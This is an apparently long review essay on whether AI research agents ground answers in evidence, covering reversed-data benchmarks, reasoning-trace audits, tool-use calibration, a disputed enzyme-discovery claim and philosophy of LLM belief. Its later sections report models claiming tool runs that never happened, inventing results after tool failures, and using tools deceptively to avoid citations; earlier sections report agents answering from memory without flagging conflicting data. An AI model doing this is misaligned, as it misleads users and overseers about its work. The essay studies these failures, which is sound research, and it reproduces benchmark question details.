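Here a is the agent's answer, E is the original data, E₋ is the version without the evidence and Eᵣ is the reversed version. The official answer is c, and c′ is the answer that the reversed data support. A flag is an explicit statement that the data don't support an answer. Agents aren't penalized for knowing the answer beforehand, as long as they respond when the data change.

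One question is which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells", the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the original data support PECAM1. The withdrawn version of the data lacks PECAM1. In the reversed version, PECAM1 and PAX7 have swapped values in every cell, so the data support PAX7.

All 16 runs, with five models, chose PECAM1 on the original data, and all 16 chose it again after the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but picked it anyway as "the only option left". Only the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs flagged that the data couldn't decide the question, and they also switched to PAX7 on the reversed data. Two GPT-5.6 Terra runs switched to PAX7 but hadn't flagged the missing gene, which suggests they answered by elimination. The other 11 runs kept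 PECAM1 throughout, which suggests they recalled the answer. Accuracy on this question was 100 per cent, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19 per cent.

This example is a little unfair to the agents. The question asks which gene the researchers used, and swapping two columns in a file doesn't change what they did. Elimination can also be good reasoning. If exactly one of four options is right and the data rule out three, the fourth must be the answer, and the data helped the agent reach it. Under the formula, the agent gets credit for this only if it also says that the data are insufficient.

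### Right answers with and without the data

The table shows the results for all 18 questions, in per cent.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed data | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
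| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100 | not tested | 67 | 39 |

The first three agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. On average they were right 95 per cent of the time with the data and 83 per cent without it, a difference of only 12 points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was lower, at 41 per cent. Chance explains little of that drop, because harmless shuffling changed their answers no more often than repeating a run did.

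After the researchers withdrew the evidence, these agents said in 35 per cent of runs that the data couldn't answer the question. In 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the official answer, probably because the format required them to pick an option. Reversed data are the better test because they support one of the options. The agents chose that option in 61 per cent of runs and kept the official answer in 30 per cent.

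Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer when the evidence disappeared but didn't say that anything was missing. If agents get credit only for saying that evidence is missing, they all score between 17 and 28 per cent. The ranking is also uncertain because it rests on only 18 questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the 95 per cent interval for how often it followed reversed data runs from 39 to 80 per cent.

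### When is it reasonable to distrust the data?

As with retrieved documents, a well-founded memory can reasonably outweigh evidence against it. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that PECAM1 is the right marker, and one file in 200 has PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped. If the file points to PAX7, the file is about five times as likely to be wrong as the agent's memory, so the agent should keep PECAM1. Claude Sonnet 5 openly did something similar in one run, after the researchers had moved the activity of RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. The agent reported that the RHO column looked mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology.

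Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept the official answer, it never mentioned a conflict. This is a strong reply, because a scientist who decides that a file is faulty should tell whoever supplied it. Suspicion also doesn't explain why agents often ignored reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. Agents followed these reversals in 67 per cent of runs, only slightly more often than reversals in general.

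The agents weren't completely silent, however. They also had to rate how well the data supported their answer, and only 13 per cent of the runs that kept the official answer after a reversal claimed full support. Zhang and Li also object that the agents were selectively suspicious of data that contradicted the expected answer. That objection is weaker because, by the calculation above, surprising data are more likely to be faulty.

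### Hiding the gene names

To test whether memory was the obstacle, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions and their files with codes such as G21386. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use what they had learned about the genes. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to chance for four options. With data, it fell only from 94 to 91 per cent. The agents now followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent.

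So the agents could evidently analyse the data, but what they remembered about the genes probably kept them from following it, much as memory can interfere with the use of a retrieved document. On the full set, however, agents followed reversals in 62 per cent of runs on questions they had answered correctly without data and in 57 per cent of runs on the others. This fits the explanation less well, because memory should have interfered less on the others. Hiding the names also removes any other hints they contain, so recall may not be the only cause.

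Answers can follow the evidence and still be wrong. Zhang and Li also used four problems with artificial data, so the agents could rely little on memory. In one, about loops in DNA, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups, and exactly −1.87 after the researchers swapped the groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so neither estimate earned credit on the benchmark.

### Evidence in the written record

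Zhang and Li's test compares answers without examining the reasoning behind them. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined that reasoning in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks were mostly routine, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution while using as little of the sample as possible.

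To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers sampled traces, the records of an agent's written reasoning, actions and results. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. It then linked related steps, for example where a piece of evidence contradicts a hypothesis. If an agent writes that the solution may contain silver, adds chloride and sees no precipitate, the labels are hypothesis, test and evidence. If it then crosses silver off the list, that step is an update. The researchers searched the resulting graphs of steps and links for patterns, such as a result that no later step uses.

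Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 per cent of traces. They stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it in 53 per cent, and never updated a belief in 71 per cent. They revised a belief after a refutation in 26 per cent of traces, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7 per cent.

The 68 per cent is the share of traces in which agents ignored evidence, not the share of evidence they ignored. It was highest in the routine domains, at 82 per cent, and lowest in those that depended on hypotheses, at 60 per cent. Many results in a routine workflow probably just confirm that a step worked, and an agent can reasonably move on without discussing them. The 26 per cent isn't the rate at which agents gave up refuted beliefs, because an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had no refutation to respond to. Ríos-García and colleagues say that human practitioners,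 unlike the agents, adapt their reasoning to the task, but they labelled only traces from models.

The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 traces, the labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with people 95.7 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 92.6 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement is expected, because an expert had revised the labelling instructions until the labels matched the expert's own reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled some of its own work, since it was one of the three models tested, along with GPT-4o from 2024 and gpt-oss-120b from 2025.

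A more basic limit is that written reasoning may not show what drove the answer. An agent can use a result without mentioning it, or discuss a result at length and then answer from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 did the latter when it noted that PECAM1 was missing. The labels capture what an agent wrote about its evidence, while the reversed files show whether the evidence affected the answer. Results from those files show a similar weakness in models from 2026.

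### What might help

The simplest remedy is to let the agent decline to answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents never chose it on intact data and chose it in 57 per cent of runs on withdrawn data. On withdrawn data, the share of credit they earned for the official answer fell from 77 to 31 per cent. The option helped little on reversed data, where the right response is a different answer.

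Better grading can also help. In one setup, a language model graded the agents' analyses against the official answer. It scored a run that followed reversed data higher than one that ignored the reversed data only about 12 per cent of the time. This rose to 83 per cent when the instructions added that matching the official answer wasn't enough. The stricter grader still gave some credit for answers that no longer had any evidence behind them.

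*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold that makes an agent keep a record of its beliefs. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a probability and a written reason. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and the software records every change. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. In one run, a hypothesis started at 0.35 and fell to 0.16 after a test, so the agent could mark it as refuted.

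Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a particular simulation program favours, and why. The agent using the protocol, which ran on GPT-5.5, usually changed its beliefs after gathering evidence. An agent with the same model and simulation tools but an ordinary planning scaffold spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and recorded no changes of belief. The comparison is biased towards the protocol, because its registry counted these changes automatically, while the planning agent would have had to write them out unprompted. They ran each agent only three times and didn't compare how often the two reached correct conclusions.

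The protocol also leaves the most important judgements to the agent, which chooses the probabilities and certifies its own results as trustworthy. The certification rule covers computations and analyses, but the agent can also attach literature as evidence, so a remembered fact might change a belief quite easily. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have chosen its high probabilities well or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. The protocol's clearest benefit is that a person or independent software can check the record afterwards.

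Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that scaffolds can solve the problem. In their statistical model of success, reasoning ability, measured by separate test questions, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. But they compared only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model expressed its tool calls. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning, so the small effect may not extend to scaffolds in general. Their view has stronger support from a second experiment, in which agents on the harder tasks did no better than usual when given the first steps of an earlier successful run, and improved only when given nearly the whole run.

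They therefore propose to make reasoning itself a target of training. Ordinary training on final answers doesn't favor analysis over memory, because a remembered answer earns the same reward as a reasoned one. But if training rewards traces that look good, a model could learn to write that it has updated its beliefs while still answering from memory.

If training rewarded models for responding correctly when data is withdrawn or reversed, they would find it harder to earn the reward with words alone. Similar training worked for documents, as models trained on passages with swapped names followed the passage far more often. Developers would need many verified files, which Zhang and Li had to build by hand. The training would also need some examples in which the file really is faulty, or the model might learn to believe any file it is given.

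### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found a new enzyme system in a large collection of DNA sequences. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company's biologists had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look.

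One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats sit next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase and the gene for an unknown protein, and they resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART. Its function is still unknown, and other scientists hadn't reviewed the preprint when the company announced the discovery. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein.

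Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group's unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He says he first detected the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. The group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays a New York Times report. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

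He gave CNN two possible explanations in a report that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Information about his work may have reached the model through training, or people may have contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggests. He considers the second more plausible. He says he isn't claiming that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and that he couldn't demonstrate that it did. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to those conversations, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

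Both groups may have found the same thing, which Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says often happens in science. He also points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The instruction to look for interesting reverse transcriptases was broad, but it directed the agents to one family of enzymes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real shift, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data.

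A test with altered data could settle part of the dispute. If Anthropic scrambled the repeats in the DNA files and the agents still reported them, the finding must have come from memory or from the instructions. If the agents stopped reporting them, the finding depended on the data, but that wouldn't show that Claude had made the discovery on its own, because an agent told to look for repeats beside this particular enzyme would also find them only when they were there. To rule that out, outsiders would need the complete instructions, including anything the scientists added during the search, and would have to repeat the search without any hints.

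## Does the system know when to look things up and how sure to be?

Few users can rerun an agent on altered data to see whether its answer depends on the data. Users mostly have to rely on its stated confidence and its account of what it looked up or ran. The stated confidence is often too high, and some models' accounts include searches or calculations that never took place.

### Calibration in numbers

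To measure calibration, researchers compare stated confidence with accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states a confidence each time. It gives 90 per cent for 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60 per cent for the other 50, of which 30 are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

0.5 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

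Another measure, mean confidence on wrong answers, covers only the mistakes. The model made 10 mistakes at 90 per cent confidence and 20 at 60 per cent, so the mean is (10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6) / 30 = 0.70. A high value is a bad sign, because users are most likely to believe confident errors, but it doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. A model that always gives 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its mean confidence on wrong answers is 0.90.

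### Confidence with search and with code

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the second measure to test whether tools make models overconfident. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion weights, in three ways: without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that trained it to use the tool. The tool was search for two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and Python for three sets of maths problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, mean confidence on the questions the model got wrong all three ways.

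| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5 (0.879) | 34.3 (0.901) | 43.1 (0.948) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7 (0.859) | 22.4 (0.911) | 27.4 (0.967) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2 (0.968) | 4.4 (0.915) | 18.2 (0.868) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7 (0.968) | 5.8 (0.904) | 19.8 (0.879) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4 (0.971) | 48.6 (0.913) | 77.0 (0.890) |

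Training raised accuracy with both tools, but it made the model more confident in its errors when using search and less confident in them when using code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the type of tool. Evidence tools, such as web search, return open-ended and often noisy information. A search usually returns something even if nothing relevant exists, and the model may become more confident simply because it searched. Verification tools, such as code interpreters and calculators, give deterministic feedback, including an error message when a program crashes.

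### Is it the tool or the question?

The experiment can't show whether the tool or the kind of question caused the difference, because the model used search only on factual questions and code only on maths. Its confidence on the maths problems also started at about 0.97, which left it little room to rise. A better test would offer each tool for the same questions, such as how many Fridays fall on the 13th in 2026, which a model can either look up or compute.

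Code didn't make the model well calibrated either. On AIME 2024, the trained model was right 18.2 per cent of the time, yet its average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.868. Its calibration error was 0.692, worse than the search-trained model's 0.528 on Natural Questions.

Search may have improved overall calibration on Natural Questions. If the model's average confidence without search was about 0.88, the same as on its wrong answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.72. After training, the gap was 0.528 because accuracy had risen much more than confidence. On HotpotQA, the gap barely changed by the same estimate, from 0.67 to 0.70.

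The small model's confidence also seems to depend little on what the search returns. When Xuan and colleagues replaced a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with commercial web search, the model's accuracy on another set of factual questions rose from 34.8 to 76.2 per cent, and its calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.213. Assuming it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96 per cent with the Wikipedia copy and 98 per cent with web search. Better pages closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy, with no sign that the model had improved at evaluating them.

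The two categories are also less distinct than they sound. Xuan and colleagues count database queries as verification, but there is no more warning when a query leaves out 40 orders than when a search returns a bad result.

### What larger models show

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) comes closest to replicating the search result on larger models. The current version reports tests from August 2026 on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models, using 783 questions about facts from before their training cutoffs. With web search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 90.7 per cent, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. Both measures also rose for the other three models.

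These figures can't all be right. A model that is right 90.7 per cent of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.093 on average, even if it claims certainty every time. Kale describes the models as systematically overconfident, yet all four have calibration errors above the limit set by their accuracy. The accuracy figures also imply that GPT-5 got about 192 questions wrong without search, while another table lists 418. So it remains unclear whether search makes large models overconfident.

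Two other tests used larger models but measured something else. In a preliminary experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), web search more than doubled Claude Sonnet's median error when estimating quantities and raised Gemini Pro's by 77 per cent. GPT-5.2, the weakest model without search, may have improved. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to assign scientific claims to the correct confidence category, and search raised its accuracy from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent. This shows that the model could find out how well established a claim is, which is different from knowing how likely its own answers are to be right.

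### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary training on final answers penalises a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one. Xuan and colleagues therefore trained agents with rewards that also score the stated confidence. One such reward, which they adapted from earlier work, is

R = c − λ(q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The average penalty is smallest when q equals the model's true chance of being right.

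With λ = 1, however, a model that states its true chance p of being right gets an average reward of only p². For a question it has a 20 per cent chance of getting right, that is 0.04, barely above the 0 for a nonsense answer given with zero confidence. Training with this reward cut the 3-billion-weight model's calibration error on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.091, but also cut its accuracy from 43.1 to 22.3 per cent.

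The reward that Xuan and colleagues propose keeps right and wrong answers apart:

R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer

R = −β₂q² for a wrong answer

The constants β₁ and β₂ are positive, so a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. With this reward, accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.5 per cent and the calibration error was 0.303. If the two constants are equal, the formula is a rescaled version of the earlier one with λ below 1. Otherwise, the model no longer earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. Unsurprisingly, then, the earlier reward with λ = 1/3 did nearly as well, with 44.5 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.307.

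The method helped less when models used code on the hardest maths problems, reducing calibration error on AIME 2024 only from 0.692 to 0.573. All the models in these training tests had 7 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not carry over to commercial agents.

### When is a search worth making?

A model's confidence also matters when it decides whether to search. Suppose avoiding one wrong answer is worth making 100 searches. A search that raises the chance of a right answer from 60 to 90 per cent is then worth 30 searches. One that raises it from 99 to 99.5 per cent is worth only half a search, so the model shouldn't make it. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 99 per cent when the true figure is 60 will skip a search it needs.

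Kale also tested the four models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after their training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models failed to search for 6 to 12.5 per cent of these questions, and got every one of those wrong. But skipped searches were the smaller problem. GPT-5 answered 71.4 per cent correctly when it managed its own searches, and 90.9 per cent when a simple program always searched Google first and gave it a summary. Skipped searches can account for at most eight points of that gap. In most of the failures that Kale had annotators examine, the model had written a poor query or relied on poor sources. (The program used a different search system, which may also explain part of the gap.)

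Whether a search helps can depend on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, search improved forecasts about macroeconomics and sports, but often had little effect on forecasts about politics and about science and technology, or made them worse.

Models can also search too much. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) raised the limit on how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make. Its accuracy improved most with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while the cost per correct response kept rising. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled that cost and added half a percentage point of accuracy.

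### Declining to answer

Some questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", have no answer. Xie and colleagues compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent. On the unanswerable ones, models declined to answer, expressed doubt or asked for clarification in 47.7 per cent of cases with search, down from 54.7 per cent without it.

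Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, so search did little harm to most models' ability to decline. The test is also strict in places. It counts "What is the capital of Georgia?" as unanswerable because the user might mean the US state, but answering "Tbilisi" is at most a minor error.

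Models declined to answer more often when the search results included evidence against an answer. Such pages may be scarce, since people rarely write down obvious negative facts, such as that tigers don't lay eggs.

Models have a similar difficulty with images. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses 22,831 multiple-choice questions about photographs, all with "None of the above" as the last option, which is the right answer to 14.6 per cent of them. Of the 27 models in the paper's current version, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, at 77.3 per cent, but it chose "None of the above" for only 51.8 per cent of the questions where that was the right answer. People rejected false options considerably more reliably, although they were no better at recognising what was in the pictures.

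A prompt urging caution did little to fix this. Across 20 openly available models, it raised the rate of choosing "None of the above" from 25.7 to 37.4 per cent when that was the correct answer, but also from 5.2 to 11.2 per cent when it was wrong. Tong and colleagues conclude that the prompt made models more likely to reject the options but no better at telling when they should. The test covers only part of humility, because "None of the above" is still a claim about the picture, and there was no option for a model to say, as it should, that it couldn't make the picture out.

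### Reporting tools that never ran

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool to do so. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested for this behaviour in 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, agents reported results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5 per cent of runs, and the detection rules probably missed some cases.

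The scaffold caused much of the problem. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the scaffold accepted the answer and never ran the call. A model asked about the weather could therefore write a correct tool call and then make up the temperature. A scaffold that stops the model after each call would prevent this error. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025.

Invented results are hard to spot from the answer alone. Three people labelled 100 of the runs, with only a description of each task to compare the answer with. The majority accepted eight runs in which the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. An automatic check for matching words passed Gemini 2.0 Flash in 63.4 per cent of runs, but when Gurram checked the tool calls and the values they returned, only 5.6 per cent were correct.

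A model can also run a tool, get nothing useful back and answer anyway. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that always failed. In 14.1 per cent of 688 cases, the model gave a value the tool hadn't supplied, passed on a corrupted value as the answer, or gave a false reason for declining. This never happened when the tool returned an error status, but it happened 45.3 per cent of the time when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

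This is better evidence that visible failures keep models honest than the comparison of search with code, because the questions were of the same kind throughout. It also suggests a simple remedy. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, the rate fell to 0.87 per cent.

When a model falsely reports using a tool, it misleads readers about where its claim came from. Suppose a model gets long multiplications right 60 per cent of the time by itself and 99 per cent of the time with Python. A user who reads that the model ran Python will expect 99 per cent accuracy, even if the answer came from the weights. Readers can open a cited page, but they often can't see whether a program ran, so the scaffold should show them its own log of the calls. Even a genuine call can mislead. OpenAI lists "Uses Calculator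 Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, and a log would show only that the calculator had run.

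## Does a system with these sources know things itself?

When a chatbot correctly answers that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, people naturally say it knew. Shanahan (2022) uses this example in *Talking About Large Language Models* to ask whether "knew" means the same here as it would for a friend who gave the same answer. Philosophers argue separately about whether the system's word "Burundi" is about the country at all, whether the system has beliefs, and whether its true answers count as knowledge. These questions can have different answers. A map of Paris is about Paris but has no beliefs, and a person who makes a lucky guess can believe something true without knowing it.

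### Are its words about anything?

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every unfamiliar word leads only to more unfamiliar words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this case in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

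Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the two kinds of sensory representation he wanted. An iconic representation is a sort of copy of what an object projects onto the sense organs, and a categorical one keeps only the features that identify the object's category. Together they would give meaning to a basic set of words, and the system could build the rest from those. If it already had meanings for "horse" and "stripes", for example, it could define a zebra as a striped horse. Harnad expected neural networks to supply the sensory part, so a language model with a vision encoder looks rather like the hybrid he proposed.

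*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes a similar argument about language models. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages without seeing what the words describe. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering. It may manage small talk, but Bender and Koller expect it to fail when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult.

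This prediction has held up poorly for language models, which often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The comparison is not quite fair, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a model's training text includes many descriptions of coconuts and catapults. But Bender and Koller also define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. By that definition, even perfect answers would be meaningless without an intention behind them, so testing the answers could not show that they have meaning.

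Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can escape the problem. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for several things. A system might connect the word "dog" to stored images of dogs, to other words such as "pet", to a database of facts about dogs, or to what a conversation partner means by it. They argue that none of these connections makes the word about dogs unless something also connects it to dogs themselves. They call this last connection referential grounding. They therefore think Harnad's solution falls short, because it connects a word to a sensory representation that needs its own connection to the world.

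In their view, a suitable causal history can provide that connection, and some text-only models, particularly those trained on human ratings, may already have such a history. Presumably this is because raters reward factually correct answers, so training favours internal states that match the facts. But ratings often reflect how an answer reads, so the argument seems stronger for models whose rewards depend on whether a program works. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) looks for the connection in the text itself. The way people combine words carries traces of the real things they talk about, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

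Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, questions whether thought needs senses. He imagines a system that has never had senses or mental images but judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that such a "pure thinker" is possible unless something hidden in the nature of thought rules it out, and he finds no convincing candidate. If it could also use language, it could think about particular people and things, such as Obama. Its use of the name "Obama" would trace back to him through other speakers, like that of people who have only read about him in newspapers.

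Chalmers accepts that a thinker without colour vision could use the word "red" competently but would only partly understand it. He argues that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought in language models, but he doesn't claim that they actually think.

These positions imply different things about images and action, and different evidence bears on each.

| Position | What images or action would add | Evidence that would bear on it | What no experiment can settle |
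|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad | The missing connection, if basic words become tied to sensory categories | Whether a system can use those categories to identify new objects | Whether identifying objects gives words a meaning for the system |
| Bender and Koller | They take the system outside the argument, which covers training on form alone | Whether text-only models fail on practical questions about unfamiliar objects | Whether words need an intention behind them to have meaning |
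| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Nothing that is either necessary or sufficient | Whether training makes internal states depend on facts about the world | Whether that kind of causal history is enough for meaning |
| Chalmers | Perhaps a full grasp of "red", if the system has sensory experience | A discovery that even arithmetical thought depends on the senses | Whether a thinker that people can imagine is really possible |

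The appeal to other speakers seems the most convincing, because it also explains how people can talk about places they have never seen. Few people who mention Burundi have been there, and a text-only model's use of the word is connected to the country through much the same chain of speakers and writers. But this may show only that the model's words refer to Burundi, as the words in a printed atlas do, and not that the model itself refers to anything.

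### Does it have beliefs?

Shanahan's paper leaves meaning aside and concentrates on belief. Its main argument runs as follows:

1. A system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world.
2. A language model by itself only computes which tokens are likely to come next, and has no access to an outside reality against which to check them.
3. A simple chatbot adds a prompt and a way of taking turns, which don't give it that access either.
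4. So neither the model nor the simple chatbot has beliefs.

In support of the second premise, Shanahan compares two completions. A model that completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi" is doing the same kind of thing as when it completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", and nobody can know *that* twinkle twinkle little. The comparison shows that predicting words isn't the same as knowing a fact, but it doesn't establish his further claim that nothing inside the model is sensitive to truth. Small models trained on both correct and wrong solutions, after all, preferred the correct ones when the mistakes were random. However, they could have learned that preference from consistency within the text, so it doesn't give them the outside access that the premise says they lack.

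Shanahan doesn't object to people saying in everyday conversation that a chatbot knows something, just as they say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. He calls this the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

A system that regularly consults Wikipedia seems to get around the second premise. Shanahan replies that this moves the question from the model to the whole system, because the model inside it still only predicts tokens. He finds it more tempting to say that the whole system has beliefs, but still urges caution. He argues that a person who checks Wikipedia belongs to a community that shares a world and a common evolutionary history. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he identifies a real difference between people and machines but doesn't explain why it should matter for updating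 on evidence. Wikipedia provides only testimony, but most people's beliefs about Burundi also rest on testimony.

Pictures provide more direct evidence, but a vision model may respond to the wrong thing in them. It could answer "dog" because the photograph shows a kennel, which often appeared with dogs in its training pictures. Researchers can test for this by removing the dog and leaving the kennel. The miscounted legs in altered animal pictures were a related fault. Shanahan considers it less problematic to speak of a system's beliefs if it checks its claims about an image and is then trained not to repeat the false ones.

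Whether a body helps depends on how the system uses it. Shanahan's example is SayCan, a robot system from 2022. To help the robot clear up a spill, a language model scored possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate which actions were feasible. The model had learned language from text alone, not by talking to people while doing things with them, and it used language only to name a few simple actions. Shanahan therefore thinks a wise engineer might hesitate to say that the robot really understood its situation.

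In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says the paper's claim is about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He rejects the common reading that chatbots can't have beliefs because they are just next-token predictors. He writes that the word applies most naturally when someone walks over to a pot, sees whether it is full of water, and changes what they do and say as a result. Each added capability, such as images, web pages, Python, or a robot's camera and limbs, brings a system closer to that situation, and the word needs fewer caveats. This makes belief a matter of degree, so the numbered argument no longer leads to a simple no for most current systems.

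Several of his descriptions from 2022 are also out of date. His simple chatbot needed a hidden sample dialogue in its prompt to behave like a conversation partner. Developers now train models on conversations, and most systems in use can search or run code. He described training on human ratings as slightly skewing a model of human text, but that description doesn't fit training that rewards a model when its program works well. Robots now do more than fetch sponges, as in his example, and GPT-6 Astra did a small-scale version of going to look at the pot when it checked its theory about the guards in an ARC-AGI-3 game.

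Other parts of his account still hold. Language models haven't learned to speak by living among people, and what an agent finds out during a run normally lasts only as long as its context or notes. Agents also don't reliably meet the "appropriately" condition in the first premise, since they often kept a remembered answer after researchers had reversed the data. If future agents followed such changes reliably, the case for calling their states beliefs would be stronger. But no experiment can determine how much of human life a system must share before "belief" applies without caveats, because that depends on how people decide to use the word.

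### Do its true answers count as knowledge?

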